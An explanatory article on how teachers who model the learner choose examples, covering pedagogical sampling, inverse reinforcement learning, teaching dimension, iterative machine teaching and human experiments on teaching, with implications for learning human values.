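# How teachers who model the learner choose examples, and what this does for value learning

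## What does it mean to choose examples with the learner in mind?

Teaching by example means conveying something general, such as a concept, a skill or a set of preferences, through particular cases. The teacher supplies examples, demonstrations or ratings, and the learner draws conclusions from them. Either may be a person or a computer program. Cognitive scientists study pedagogical sampling, which is how people choose examples for one another. Computer scientists work on machine teaching, the search for the training set that is smallest or easiest to provide and still brings a learner, whose way of learning is known, to a chosen target. In robotics and AI, the target is often what a person wants, and the examples are that person's own actions.

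A pedagogic teacher chooses examples for what the learner will infer from them, while a literal teacher does the task well or gives typical examples without considering what anyone will infer. Pedagogic teaching therefore requires a learner model, which represents what the learner believes and how those beliefs will update. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner just avoids contaminating the other food, but someone teaching a complete novice makes sure the novice sees them wash their hands after handling the raw meat, because the novice needs to learn that step.

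Methods for teaching machines people's values from behaviour have typically assumed that the person isn't trying to teach, like the cook who is only making dinner. Would a machine learn those values faster, or more accurately, from someone who treats it as a learner? Answering that takes some probability theory, which is easiest to follow if we start with numbers and then move on to values.

### Beliefs before and after an example

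A learner starts with a set of hypotheses, the candidate answers that it is willing to consider, and a prior, the probability that it gives to each of them in advance. After an example it holds revised probabilities, the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(hypothesis | example) = P(example | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ (the sum of that product over all hypotheses)

The factor P(example | hypothesis), called the likelihood, is the chance of seeing this example if the hypothesis is true. It depends on how the example came about. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) observed that models of learning had mostly ignored how examples come about or had assumed some random process.

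Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999) uses a game that shows how much the choice of examples matters. A hidden computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the learner must work out which ones from a few that it accepts. Suppose only two concepts are possible, "even numbers" (50 members) and "multiples of ten" (10 members), and the learner gives each a prior of one half. The learner now sees the number 20.

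Shafto and colleagues call it weak sampling when someone picks a number at random from the whole hundred and then reports that the program accepts it. The number 20 is equally likely to come up under either concept, so the learner's probability for each stays at one half. In strong sampling, someone draws at random from the members of the concept. The number 20 then has one chance in 50 under "even numbers" and one in 10 under "multiples of ten", so the posterior for "even numbers" is (1/50) ÷ (1/50 + 1/10), or 1/6.

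Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller concepts the size principle, and it gets stronger with each example that fits. Two multiples of ten in a row lower the probability of "even numbers" to 1/26, and four lower it to 1/626. The eight people in his experiment generalised in much the same way. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they overwhelmingly followed the rule "multiples of ten", though all four numbers are also even.

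### The teaching rule

Random drawing is a poor description of teaching. Ho and colleagues compare two sets of examples for "even numbers", {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. A process that draws at random, with replacement, from a finite list of even numbers is equally likely to produce either set, but a novice who saw the first would probably conclude that the lesson was about the number 2.

Shafto and colleagues therefore make the choice of example depend on its effect:

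P(example | concept) ∝ P(learner infers concept | example)^α

For each example that is true of the concept, the teacher estimates the probability the learner would give to the right answer after seeing it. The teacher then chooses examples in proportion (∝) to that probability raised to the power α. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours more helpful examples. At α = 0 all true examples are equally likely, so random drawing is a special case of the rule. At α = 1 an example that leaves the learner twice as confident in the right answer is twice as likely to be chosen. As α approaches infinity, the teacher chooses only the examples that give the right answer the highest probability.

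Suppose a teacher of "even numbers" must choose between 14 and 20 as an example, for a learner who assumes examples are drawn at random from the concept. After seeing 14, the learner gives "even numbers" a probability of 1, since 14 is not a multiple of ten. After seeing 20, the learner gives it a probability of 1/6. With α = 1, the weights are 1 and 1/6, so the teacher picks 14 six times in seven. With α = 2, the proportion rises to 36 in 37, and with α = 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick either number.

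When the teacher can choose any of the fifty even numbers, forty of them settle the matter at once and ten do not. A literal teacher who draws at random picks a decisive number 80 per cent of the time, while a teacher with α = 1 picks one 96 per cent of the time. The literal teacher needs two examples to reach 96 per cent.

The rule favours examples that fit few rival hypotheses. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended it beyond numbers to necklaces of ten beads in two colours, each of which had to convey three short patterns. For the patterns 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 is consistent with 13 wrong sets of patterns and 0001100011 with 46, so the rule prefers the first. The rule described the necklaces people made better than random selection did.

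Shafto and colleagues justify the softer rule, which lets a teacher sometimes give second-best examples, by arguing that strict maximising is ideal only for a teacher who knows the learner's hypotheses, prior and likelihood perfectly. A teacher who spreads their choices over several good examples depends less on having all three exactly right. Shafto and colleagues fixed α at 1 in their results, while Ham and colleagues estimated it separately for each participant.

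So far the learner has assumed that every example is drawn at random. A learner who knows that a teacher chose the example can learn more from it. With α = 1 and all fifty even numbers available, a teacher of "even numbers" would show 20 once in 250 times, whereas a teacher of "multiples of ten" would show it once in ten. By Bayes' rule, the learner now gives "even numbers" a probability of 1/26. One example the learner believes a teacher chose has the same effect here as two multiples of ten drawn at random.

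The teacher can anticipate this too and will then avoid 20 more strictly, so the learner can draw an even stronger conclusion. Another round brings the figure to 1/106, and further rounds bring it towards zero. Shafto and colleagues define ideal teaching and learning as the fixed point of this process, where another round changes nothing. In the number game, the fixed point is a kind of code in which 20 means "multiples of ten" and 14 means "even numbers". Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people run through these rounds in their heads. The fixed point is not always unique, and the initial distribution of examples can affect which one the process reaches. Teacher and learner must also share a prior and a list of hypotheses, which is easier to arrange in a game with two concepts than in ordinary life.

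### From concepts to values

A reward function scores states or actions by how much the teacher values them. Ho and colleagues used a small one, in which a player crosses a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. White tiles are worth 0 points, and each of the other three colours (orange, purple and cyan) is either safe, at 0 points, or dangerous, at −2. The learner's hypotheses are now the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible reward functions. Each example is a demonstration, a sequence of moves by someone who knows which colours are safe.

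Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring the reward function behind such behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from rewards to good behaviour.) Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem for optimal behaviour. But more than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of an action that leads by chance to one of three states. If the expert keeps taking it, a high reward in any of the three would explain why. They concluded that the learner should hold a probability distribution over reward functions, just as the learner in the number game holds one over concepts.

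For that the learner needs a likelihood, the probability of each action under each reward function. The usual choice allows for mistakes. Under noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice, people take better options more often, but not always:

P(action | reward function) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible. The parameter β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. If two actions differ in value by one point, a person with β = 0 chooses between them at random, one with β = 1 takes the better action about 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 5 does so more than 99 per cent of the time. The learner multiplies these probabilities over the steps of the demonstration and applies Bayes' rule:

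P(reward function | demonstration) ∝ P(first action | reward function) × P(second action | reward function) × … × P(reward function)

This is a literal learner, because its likelihood describes someone who is doing the task and has no thought of being watched.

Ho and colleagues model a pedagogic teacher by replacing concepts with reward functions, so that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to P(learner infers reward function | demonstration)^α. On the tile grid, a literal teacher takes an efficient route to the goal, which may teach the learner little about the colours if it crosses only white tiles. The pedagogic teacher wanders across the safe colours, stays on them even when white tiles are available, and may circle between them. This behaviour is informative because someone who was only doing the task would have little reason for it.

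In many tasks, such detours reduce the teacher's ordinary reward. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a version of the teacher that takes this loss into account. At each step, this teacher receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus equal to κ times the increase in the probability the learner assigns to the true reward function. With κ = 0, the teacher is literal. A larger κ makes the teacher give up more ordinary reward to be understood.

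### When is learning faster, and when is it more faithful?

Learning is faster when the learner needs fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) gives a standard comparison of ways to learn a cut-off point between 0 and 1. With n random, error-free examples, the learner's error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An active learner, which chooses its own questions, still has to explore to find the cut-off, but a teacher already knows where it is and can lead the learner there. The number of examples doesn't capture all the effort involved, because a single demonstration that winds over every safe colour takes more steps than a direct one. The 2013 paper therefore weighs the teacher's effort against the learner's remaining error.

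Faithfulness has two measures. For one of them, Milli and Dragan count how often the reward function the learner considers most probable is the true one. On the tile grid, random guessing would be right one time in eight.

The other measure is policy loss. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and Ramachandran and Amir define policy loss as the gap in value, under the teacher's true reward function, between the best policy and the one the learner follows based on what it inferred. A learner that wrongly thinks orange tiles are safe, and crosses two of them on the way to the goal when it could have gone around, loses four points. If it wrongly thinks orange tiles are dangerous, it loses nothing as long as an equally good route avoids them.

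The two measures can therefore give the same learner different scores, because one tests its guesses and the other tests its conduct. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its expected policy loss by acting on the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it thinks a patch of ground is 60 per cent likely to be harmless, but a wrong step would be far worse than a detour. It should go round the patch, even though its best guess is that the patch is harmless.

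### Four pairings of teacher and learner

A learner has to assume something about what kind of teacher it has. A literal learner interprets demonstrations as if the teacher were literal, while a pragmatic learner, which Milli and Dragan call the pedagogic robot, assumes the teacher is pedagogic. Either assumption may be wrong, so there are four possible combinations of teacher and learner.

Milli and Dragan illustrate literal and pedagogic teaching with a robot that does not know whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it watches one person walk by. If the grass is allowed, a literal teacher is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of one half to "grass is allowed"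 and then sees the person take the pavement. The table gives the robot's updated probability.

| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal teacher** | 1/3, which is correct | 0, which is too sure |
| **Pedagogic teacher** | 1/3, which is too cautious | 0, which is correct |

The pragmatic learner assumes that a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed, and so concludes that it is forbidden. This is a sound conclusion if the teacher is pedagogic. If the teacher is literal, it is wrong whenever the person just preferred the pavement, and the robot will then avoid the grass for no reason. The literal learner makes a milder error, which is to miss some of the information in a pedagogic teacher's examples.

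"Pedagogic" has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Shafto and colleagues. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic teacher chooses examples for a literal learner, and their pragmatic learner assumes the examples come from that teacher, so the reasoning stops after one round. In the number game, the pragmatic learner gives "even numbers" a probability of 1/26 after seeing 20. Milli and Dragan study assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. They proved that in any such game, a literal teacher with a pragmatic learner does no better than any of the other three pairings.

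## How few examples are needed when the teacher knows exactly how the learner learns?

The teaching rule in the number game ranks examples by how far each one moves the learner towards the right answer. In machine teaching, the teacher looks for the best training set as a whole. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, called this an inverse problem to machine learning, because the target is given and the training set has to be found. A teacher who knows the learner's algorithm can work out in advance what it will conclude from any set of examples. Nobody who teaches a machine their values knows the learner quite that well, but real teaching can be compared with this best case.

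### Choosing a whole training set

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, wrote the problem as a constrained optimisation:

minimise TeachingCost(D), subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is a training set, and θ̂ is what the learner learns from it. The cost is often just the number of examples, but can also include the effort of taking them in. The risk measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with the result, and ε is the most risk the teacher will accept. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the same optimisation to demonstrations, with policy loss as the risk.

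The teacher has to work out what the learner's training will produce from each possible set of examples, so the best examples depend on the learner's algorithm. Suppose the learner fits a straight line through the origin, y = θx, and the teacher wants it to learn a slope of 1. A learner that uses ordinary least squares, which picks the slope with the smallest squared error, learns this from the single example (1, 1), which lies on the line. But many learners use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for steep slopes. With a penalty weight of 1, the slope learned from a single example (x, y) is xy ÷ (x² + 1), so (1, 1) gives only 1/2. The teacher can correct for this by showing (1, 2) instead, which gives a slope of 1.

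The best single example for this learner, (1, 2), is false because it is not on the line. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a lying teacher, who may attach any label to an example, from an honest one, who must use the correct label. An honest teacher of the ridge learner can get close by showing (10, 10), which gives a slope of 100/101. That is good enough if ε is 0.01, but not if the slope has to be exact. The same mathematics describes harmful training data, since an attacker who knows how a spam filter updates can send it emails chosen to make it let certain spam through.

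### A boundary among a thousand points

In a simple example, 1,000 points in a row are numbered from left to right. Every point up to some boundary is negative and every point after it is positive. The learner knows this, and knows that both kinds occur, but does not know that the boundary lies between points 637 and 638.

Suppose the learner receives labeled points drawn at random, with repeats allowed. It can be certain of the boundary only after seeing both 637 and 638. Each draw has a 2 in 1,000 chance of producing one of them, so getting either one takes 500 draws on average. The other then has a 1 in 1,000 chance per draw and takes another 1,000 on average, for a total of 1,500. Most of the progress comes early, and after 100 draws the learner has typically narrowed the boundary to about 20 places.

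A learner that picks its own queries does far better. It asks about the middle point, learns which half contains the boundary, and then repeats this with that half. Ten halvings are enough to search 1,024 possible places, and the boundary has only 999, so the learner needs about ten queries.

A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, showing that 637 is negative and 638 is positive. With a million points instead of a thousand, random drawing would take about 1.5 million examples and querying about 20, but the teacher would still need two. Zhu and colleagues give similar figures for a cut-off between 0 and 1, where an error of at most 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, around ten queries, or two chosen examples.

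These two examples work for any learner that never contradicts its data. A teacher who knows exactly how the learner picks among the answers that fit the data can sometimes save more examples. In a space of many dimensions, countless flat boundaries separate one negative point from one positive point, but a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, always chooses the one with the widest margin on both sides. Zhu and colleagues point out that two examples are therefore enough to teach it in any number of dimensions, if the teacher places them as mirror images across the target boundary.

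### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many examples would be enough for any learner that merely discards inconsistent concepts. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits this concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest concept:

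TD(class) = the maximum, over all concepts in the class, of the size of the concept's smallest teaching set

For the boundaries above, it is 2, but it can be very large. If the program in the number game accepts either exactly one number from 1 to 100 or none at all, there are 101 possible concepts: "only 1", "only 2" and so on, plus "none". To teach "only 37", the teacher shows that the program accepts 37. To teach "none", the teacher has to show the program rejecting all 100 numbers, because after 99 rejections it might still accept the last one. With n numbers, teaching "none" takes n examples.

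Goldman and Kearns proved that no class of the same size can be harder to teach. A teacher never needs more than one example to rule out each wrong concept, so the teaching dimension is at most the number of concepts minus one. A teacher also saves no examples when the concept is "none", since a learner that asks its own questions would need the same 100 answers. The difficulty comes only from including "none", because the class has a teaching dimension of 1 without it.

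The teacher also needs many examples because the learner must identify the concept exactly. "None" and "only 37" differ on one number in a hundred. If the teacher of "none" can accept one mistake in a hundred, it doesn't need to show any examples, because every concept on the learner's list is already close enough.

Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard even when the teacher knows the learner perfectly. Each example rules out some of the wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is equivalent to the set cover problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the minimum.

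### A learner that expects help

If a helpful teacher in this version of the number game began by showing that the program rejects 12, a person would probably conclude that it accepts no numbers, without waiting for a hundred rejections. The person would reason that the teacher would have shown an accepted number if there were one. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) turned this reasoning into a general procedure in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*.

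The procedure begins with the smallest teaching sets for every concept. The teacher may then cut a teaching set down to any part of it that does not also appear in a smallest teaching set for another concept. The set for "none" consists of 100 rejections, and the sets for the other concepts contain only acceptances, so one rejection is enough to identify "none". The learner can do the same calculation, so it understands the shortened set. Teacher and learner repeat this process until no set can be cut further. Like the pragmatic learner in the number game, this learner considers what the teacher would have shown if another concept were true, but it works with certainties instead of probabilities.

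Zilles and colleagues showed how large the savings can be for rules that combine yes-or-no features with "and", such as "the first feature is absent and the second is present". Suppose there are four features and the teacher shows two positive cases, 0100 and 0111, where 1 means yes. Several rules fit both cases. But the teacher kept the first two features fixed and varied the last two, so a learner that expects help will conclude that only the first two matter. With ten features, the teaching dimension of this class is 1,024, because teaching a rule that no case can satisfy requires showing every possible case as a negative example. With the shortened teaching sets, two examples are enough for any rule, however many features there are.

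Zilles and colleagues also introduced recursive teaching. The teacher finds the concepts in a class with the smallest teaching sets, removes them, works out new teaching sets for the remaining concepts, and repeats until the class is empty. In the number game, the teacher first removes the 100 "only" concepts, which need one example each, and only "none" remains. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used in this process, so here it is 1.

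In preference-based teaching, a later approach, the learner ranks the concepts and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) noted in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* that, for finite classes, this approach needs the same number of examples as recursive teaching. If the learner ranks "none" first, it believes "none" until it sees the program accept a number, and that example identifies the right concept.

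A preference also saves an example in the row of 1,000 points. Suppose the learner always prefers the leftmost boundary that fits the examples. The teacher then only has to show that 637 is negative, and the learner places the boundary right after it.

### Why theorists forbid codes

Once a learner draws conclusions from the teacher's choices, the two could agree on a code. They would number the concepts and the points in advance, and the teacher would show point 5 to mean concept 5. Every concept would then take one example, regardless of the class or the labels. A theory that allowed this could not be used to tell which concepts are hard to teach. Zilles and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a person may not represent concepts as the machine does and so could not share its numbering.

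Goldman and Mathias proposed the most widely used rule against such codes in 1996. The teacher's examples must be true, and once they have led the learner to the right concept, further true examples must not change the learner's answer. The leftmost-boundary preference satisfies this rule. If 637 is the last negative point, any further true example is a negative point to its left or a positive point to its right, and the learner keeps its answer. The convention from the earlier number game, in which 20 means "multiples of ten" and 14 means "even numbers", also satisfies the rule, because a learner that has seen 14 keeps "even numbers" when it also sees 20.

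Suppose the teacher shows point 637 as negative to mean "the boundary is after 637", and shows point 701 as positive to mean "the boundary is after 700". Both examples are true of both boundaries, so a learner that sees the two together cannot follow both conventions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this a clash. They proved that a teacher and learner can satisfy the rule exactly when no two concepts clash, and that no method that obeys the rule can use fewer examples than the best no-clash method.

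Their example has four points in a circle, and each concept is a pair of neighbours. Under the original definition, the teacher has to show both points. In no-clash teaching, one is enough if the teacher always shows the point that comes first clockwise. This requires a small prior agreement, because the learner has to know that the direction is clockwise. There is still no generally accepted definition of collusion. Zilles and colleagues proposed instead that renumbering the points or concepts should not change the teaching, and some of their shortened teaching sets break Goldman and Mathias's rule.

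It is also unsettled how much teaching can reduce the number of examples needed in general. The standard measure of how many random examples a class requires is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that its concepts can label in every possible way. The original teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. The recursive teaching dimension is at most proportional to the square of the VC dimension, and theorists have long asked whether it is at most proportional to the VC dimension itself. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) still listed this as an open problem, along with the simpler problem of how small the smallest teaching set in a class of given VC dimension is guaranteed to be.

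Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to prove that no-clash teaching of a finite class never needs more examples than its VC dimension. The proof relies on a lemma that would also settle the simpler of the two problems, but the preprint gives only a few sentences of argument for that lemma. The claim should be treated as unverified until other theorists have checked it. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (2026) takes the teaching dimension into a new setting, using it to study how well the examples in a prompt can identify an ordering in which some items may not be comparable.

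### Learners that improve step by step

Most modern machine-learning systems do not keep a list of concepts and cross them off. They have adjustable numbers, called weights, and after each example they change the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error on it. This direction comes from the gradient, and the learning rate η sets the size of the change. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a teacher who knows the learner's current weights, its learning rate and the target weights, and who chooses one example at a time. For each possible example, the teacher can calculate how close to the target the learner would land:

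new squared distance = old squared distance + η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness

An example's difficulty is the squared length of its gradient, which measures how strongly the example changes the weights. Its usefulness measures how well that change lines up with the direction from the current weights to the target weights. At each step, the teacher picks the example that leaves the weights closest to the target.

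For example, suppose a learner has a single weight w and predicts w times x. It starts at w = 0 and should reach w = 1, so the correct answer for any x is x itself. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual squared error, each example multiplies the gap between w and 1 by 1 − 0.1x². An example with x = 1 closes 10 per cent of the gap, and one with x = 2 closes 40 per cent. An x of about 3.16, the square root of 10, closes it completely. With x = 5, the learner overshoots and ends up further from the target than it began.

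If the teacher can't use any x above 2, the best choice is x = 2 every time, and the gap shrinks to 60 per cent of its size at each step. The learner comes within a thousandth of the target after 14 examples and within a millionth after 28. Liu and colleagues call this exponential teaching, meaning that the number of examples grows with log(1/ε), so each further decimal place takes about the same number of extra examples. The learner that received random points in the boundary problem needed examples in proportion to 1/ε.

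The teacher's advantage over random examples can also be smaller. If x is drawn at random between −2 and 2, the single-weight learner needs roughly 45 examples to come within a thousandth of the target, about three times as many as with the teacher. The learner's distance from the target still shrinks exponentially, because the answers contain no errors and there is only one direction to learn.

Liu and colleagues proved that exponential teaching is possible when the teacher can construct any example up to a certain size and some example always pushes the learner towards the target without overshooting too far. Several common measures of error meet the second condition. If the teacher can only rescale examples from a fixed pool, the pool must cover enough different directions, and a poorer pool slows learning. A person who teaches by demonstration is closer to this case, because their surroundings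 limit what they can demonstrate.

Picking the best next example does not always give the best sequence, so Liu and colleagues also looked for conditions under which their teacher is never slower than random selection. One sufficient condition is that whenever one learner is closer to the target than another, it is still at least as close after the teacher gives each learner its best example. This holds for squared error when the teacher can use any example up to a given size.

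In the 2017 experiments, the teacher sped up learning for simple classifiers of handwritten digits and for the final layer of small image-recognition networks. It tended to choose easy digits before harder ones. On artificial data, a learner improved more slowly when it received the same chosen examples in random order.

### What the teacher has to know

These bounds assume that the teacher knows the target and the learner's algorithm and starting point. The starting point is the initial weights for a gradient learner, while for a learner that discards concepts it is the list of concepts the learner considers and any preferences among them.

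Small gaps in the teacher's knowledge of the learner can matter. Zhu and colleagues note that if the teacher does not know a ridge learner's penalty weight, no finite training set is certain to teach the exact slope. In the single-weight case, an example that moves the weight exactly to its target at a learning rate of 0.1 would double its distance from the target at a rate of 0.3.

A teacher can fill some of the gaps in its knowledge of the learner by questioning it. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) analysed a teacher who cannot see the learner's weights and has to infer them from its answers. Even when the questions count towards the total number of examples, this teacher keeps the exponential speed-up in most of the settings analysed. The teacher can lose the speed-up when it can only rescale examples from a fixed pool and several internal states of the learner would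 produce the same answer.

The optimisation also takes the target model as known, but a teacher may be unable to specify it. Zhu and colleagues describe someone who wants a program to extract certain information from web pages. This person knows exactly what they are looking for and can point to good examples, but could not write down the model the program needs. Such a teacher cannot solve the optimisation as written and has to choose examples by judgement. People are likely to be in the same position with their own values.

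## Do people choose examples this way?

Psychologists have tested how closely the examples people pick match the teaching rule from the number game. The rule is half of a model of teaching and learning that Shafto and Goodman introduced in 2008. Shafto and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of concept in 2014.

### Teacher and learner reason about each other

In the model, teacher and learner adjust to each other until they reach a fixed point, as they did when 20 came to mean "multiples of ten". A row of three tiles shows how this process affects examples of a shape. The teacher has a strip in mind, which may be a single tile, two neighbouring tiles or the whole row, so there are six possible strips. The teacher places two marks inside the strip, possibly both on the same tile. If the learner sees marks on the left and middle tiles and thinks they fell at random on the row, it considers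 the strip of those two tiles and the whole row equally likely.

A teacher who anticipates this learner, with α = 1, teaches the whole row by marking the two end tiles 12 times in 35, because no other strip contains both, and the left and middle tiles only 6 times in 35. To teach the two-tile strip, the teacher marks the left and middle tiles 6 times in 13. When those two tiles are marked, a learner who expects this teacher gives the two-tile strip a probability of 35/48, or about 73 per cent. Another round raises this to 81 per cent, and further rounds bring it towards certainty. At the fixed point, the teacher always marks the two ends of the strip, and the learner always guesses the shortest strip that covers the marks.

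### The rectangle game

In the game that Shafto and colleagues used, the strip becomes a rectangle on a board. The teacher marks points inside or outside the rectangle, and the learner uses them to draw it. The model predicts that a teacher who marks two points inside the rectangle will put them in opposite corners, and that a teacher who marks a point outside will put it close to the edge, where it rules out as many larger rectangles as possible.

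Seventy-three undergraduates took part, and 18 began as teachers. For each of 30 rectangles, they clicked on two points to help someone else find it. Shafto and colleagues divided each rectangle into nine cells and compared how densely the clicks fell in the four corner cells and in the other five. Random clicking would have split the density evenly, but the teachers' split was 87 to 13 in favour of the corners. The experimenters also divided the board outside the rectangle into three rings. The ring nearest the rectangle got 97 per cent of the density, the middle ring got 3 per cent, and the far ring got none.

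All 73 students then played the learner. The experimenters told 44 of them, including the 18 teachers, that a teacher had chosen the points. When both points were inside, these students drew rectangles with the points near the corners. The other 29 students chose two points themselves by clicking on them and found out whether each was inside. They did not tend to draw rectangles with the points near the corners.

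This comparison has a weakness, because the students who chose their own points saw different points from the others. A second experiment, using line lengths, separated the source of the examples from what the learner believed about them. Twenty-eight students each received 27 cards with a line on each. Most lines were medium length, and the students had to pick three cards that would teach someone the range of lengths. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, which would happen about 18 per cent of the time if the cards were drawn at random.

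Another 84 people saw three lines and judged whether new lines belonged to the same group. Half saw lines a teacher had picked, and half saw random lines. Within each half, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had picked the lines and told the rest that the lines were random. People who believed a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether or not they were right. The narrowest judgements came from people who held this belief but saw random lines. Learners therefore draw stronger conclusions from examples they think someone chose for them.

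The last experiment used an imaginary system of three parts, some of which drive others. Teachers could switch on one part at a time, twice, to show a learner the causal structure. Across three structures, the model's predictions correlated with the pairs people chose at 0.94 to 0.97. Learners also followed the model when the evidence alone was ambiguous. For example, if the teacher switches on the same part twice and all three parts come on both times, that part may drive the other two directly, or it may drive the second, which drives the third. A teacher showing such a chain would have used one turn to switch on the second part. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the examples favoured the direct structure, and those who did not had no clear preference.

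Learners were less consistent in more complicated cases. When a part unexpectedly failed to respond, only students who had just played the teacher drew the conclusion the model predicts. Similarly, when the rectangle game had one point inside and one outside, students who had already taught put the inside point in a corner more often than chance, and students who had only watched the rectangles did so less often. Choosing examples for someone else seems to help people interpret examples that others choose for them.

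Children also pick informative examples. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment by Rhodes, Gelman and Brickman in which six-year-olds had to teach that something was true of all dogs. The children tended to choose three different breeds over three dalmatians. More recent evidence comes from the bead necklaces that Ham and colleagues collected from adults in 2025.

None of the 2014 experiments paired a teacher with a learner. Students clicked to choose examples for an imagined partner, and learners in the rectangle game saw points that a program generated. The results show that people choose and interpret examples roughly as the model predicts, but they do not measure how much faster anyone learned.

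### Teaching a boundary to a robot

When a concept is a cut-off point on a line, a teacher needs only two examples, one on either side of the boundary. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested whether people would teach this way. They asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first placed photographs of objects along a ruler, from least graspable (a building) to most graspable (a toothbrush), and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. The participant then showed the robot one card at a time and told it whether the object was graspable, using as few cards as seemed necessary, as instructed.

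Nobody used the two-card solution or began near the boundary. Twenty people started with the most graspable object by their own ranking, six started with the least graspable, and five started elsewhere, but away from the middle. Lessons averaged about eight cards, and the longest had 15.

Khan and colleagues sorted the lessons into three strategies. Fourteen people began with an object from each end of the ruler and worked inwards, and another 14 moved along the ruler from one end towards the other. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were in a group that could talk freely to the robot, and they explained why each object was easy to hold, so they may have felt they had already conveyed the rule. When Khan and colleagues asked participants why they had not started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

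A preference for clear examples makes sense if the learner does not know which feature matters. The photographs differ in weight, colour, shape and much else, and a robot that sees a spoon and a sofa might think that the lesson is about colour. Khan and colleagues modelled a learner who considers cut-offs on every feature and picks at random among the rules that fit the cards so far. They scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and put the true boundary at 1/2 on the graspability scale. After one graspable card at position a and one ungraspable card at position b, the learner's expected error is

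error = [(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] ÷ [2(a − b + c)]

Here c is the sum of the gaps between the two cards on all the irrelevant features. Two random positions between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so with nine irrelevant features c is about 3. Two cards right at the boundary then leave the learner wrong half the time. Two cards from opposite ends reduce the error to about 44 per cent, because cards that are far apart on the relevant feature leave more room for cut-offs on that feature, so the learner is more likely to pick one of them. If graspability were the only feature, c would be 0. The cards at the boundary would then bring the error close to zero, and the extreme cards would leave it at 25 per cent.

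The formula also shows why a teacher should move inwards. Each new card makes it less likely that a feature such as colour separates the graspable objects from the rest by chance, so c shrinks quickly. With ten features in all, the best first pair is about 0.94 and 0.06, the second 0.82 and 0.18, the third 0.70 and 0.30, and the fourth 0.61 and 0.39. The participants who worked inwards from the ends narrowed the gap in much the same way.

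Khan and colleagues devised this explanation after seeing the data, and it covers only 14 of the 31 lessons, leaving the other two strategies unexplained. They suggested testing it with objects that have no irrelevant features, where people should start at the boundary. The rectangle game nearly meets that condition because only position on the board matters, and teachers did put their outside points right beside the edge.

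Another possible explanation is that examples near a boundary are easy to mistake for examples on the other side. Shafto and colleagues discuss an older experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, in which people taught categories of semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line. Those teachers also avoided the boundary, and so did Shafto and colleagues' model when its learner saw examples imprecisely. In the rectangle game, the computer marked every point as inside or outside, so nobody could confuse the two. Khan and colleagues' results fit either explanation. Under both, people who seem to teach badly by the standard of the two-card solution may be teaching well for a learner unlike the one in the theory.

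The order of examples can also carry information. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, which are patterns for strings of characters, by giving strings that matched and strings that didn't. The examples came in clusters, so each string depended on the ones before it, and these clusters could make learning much easier. Learning algorithms usually ignore the order because they treat examples as independent draws.

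### Showing a task instead of doing it

A person who demonstrates a task has less freedom than someone who clicks on a board, because every move also has to work as a move in the task. Ho and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people still adjust their behaviour for an observer. Both compared a "Do" group, which earned a bonus for performing the task, with a "Show" group, which could also earn a bonus based on what a partner learned by watching.

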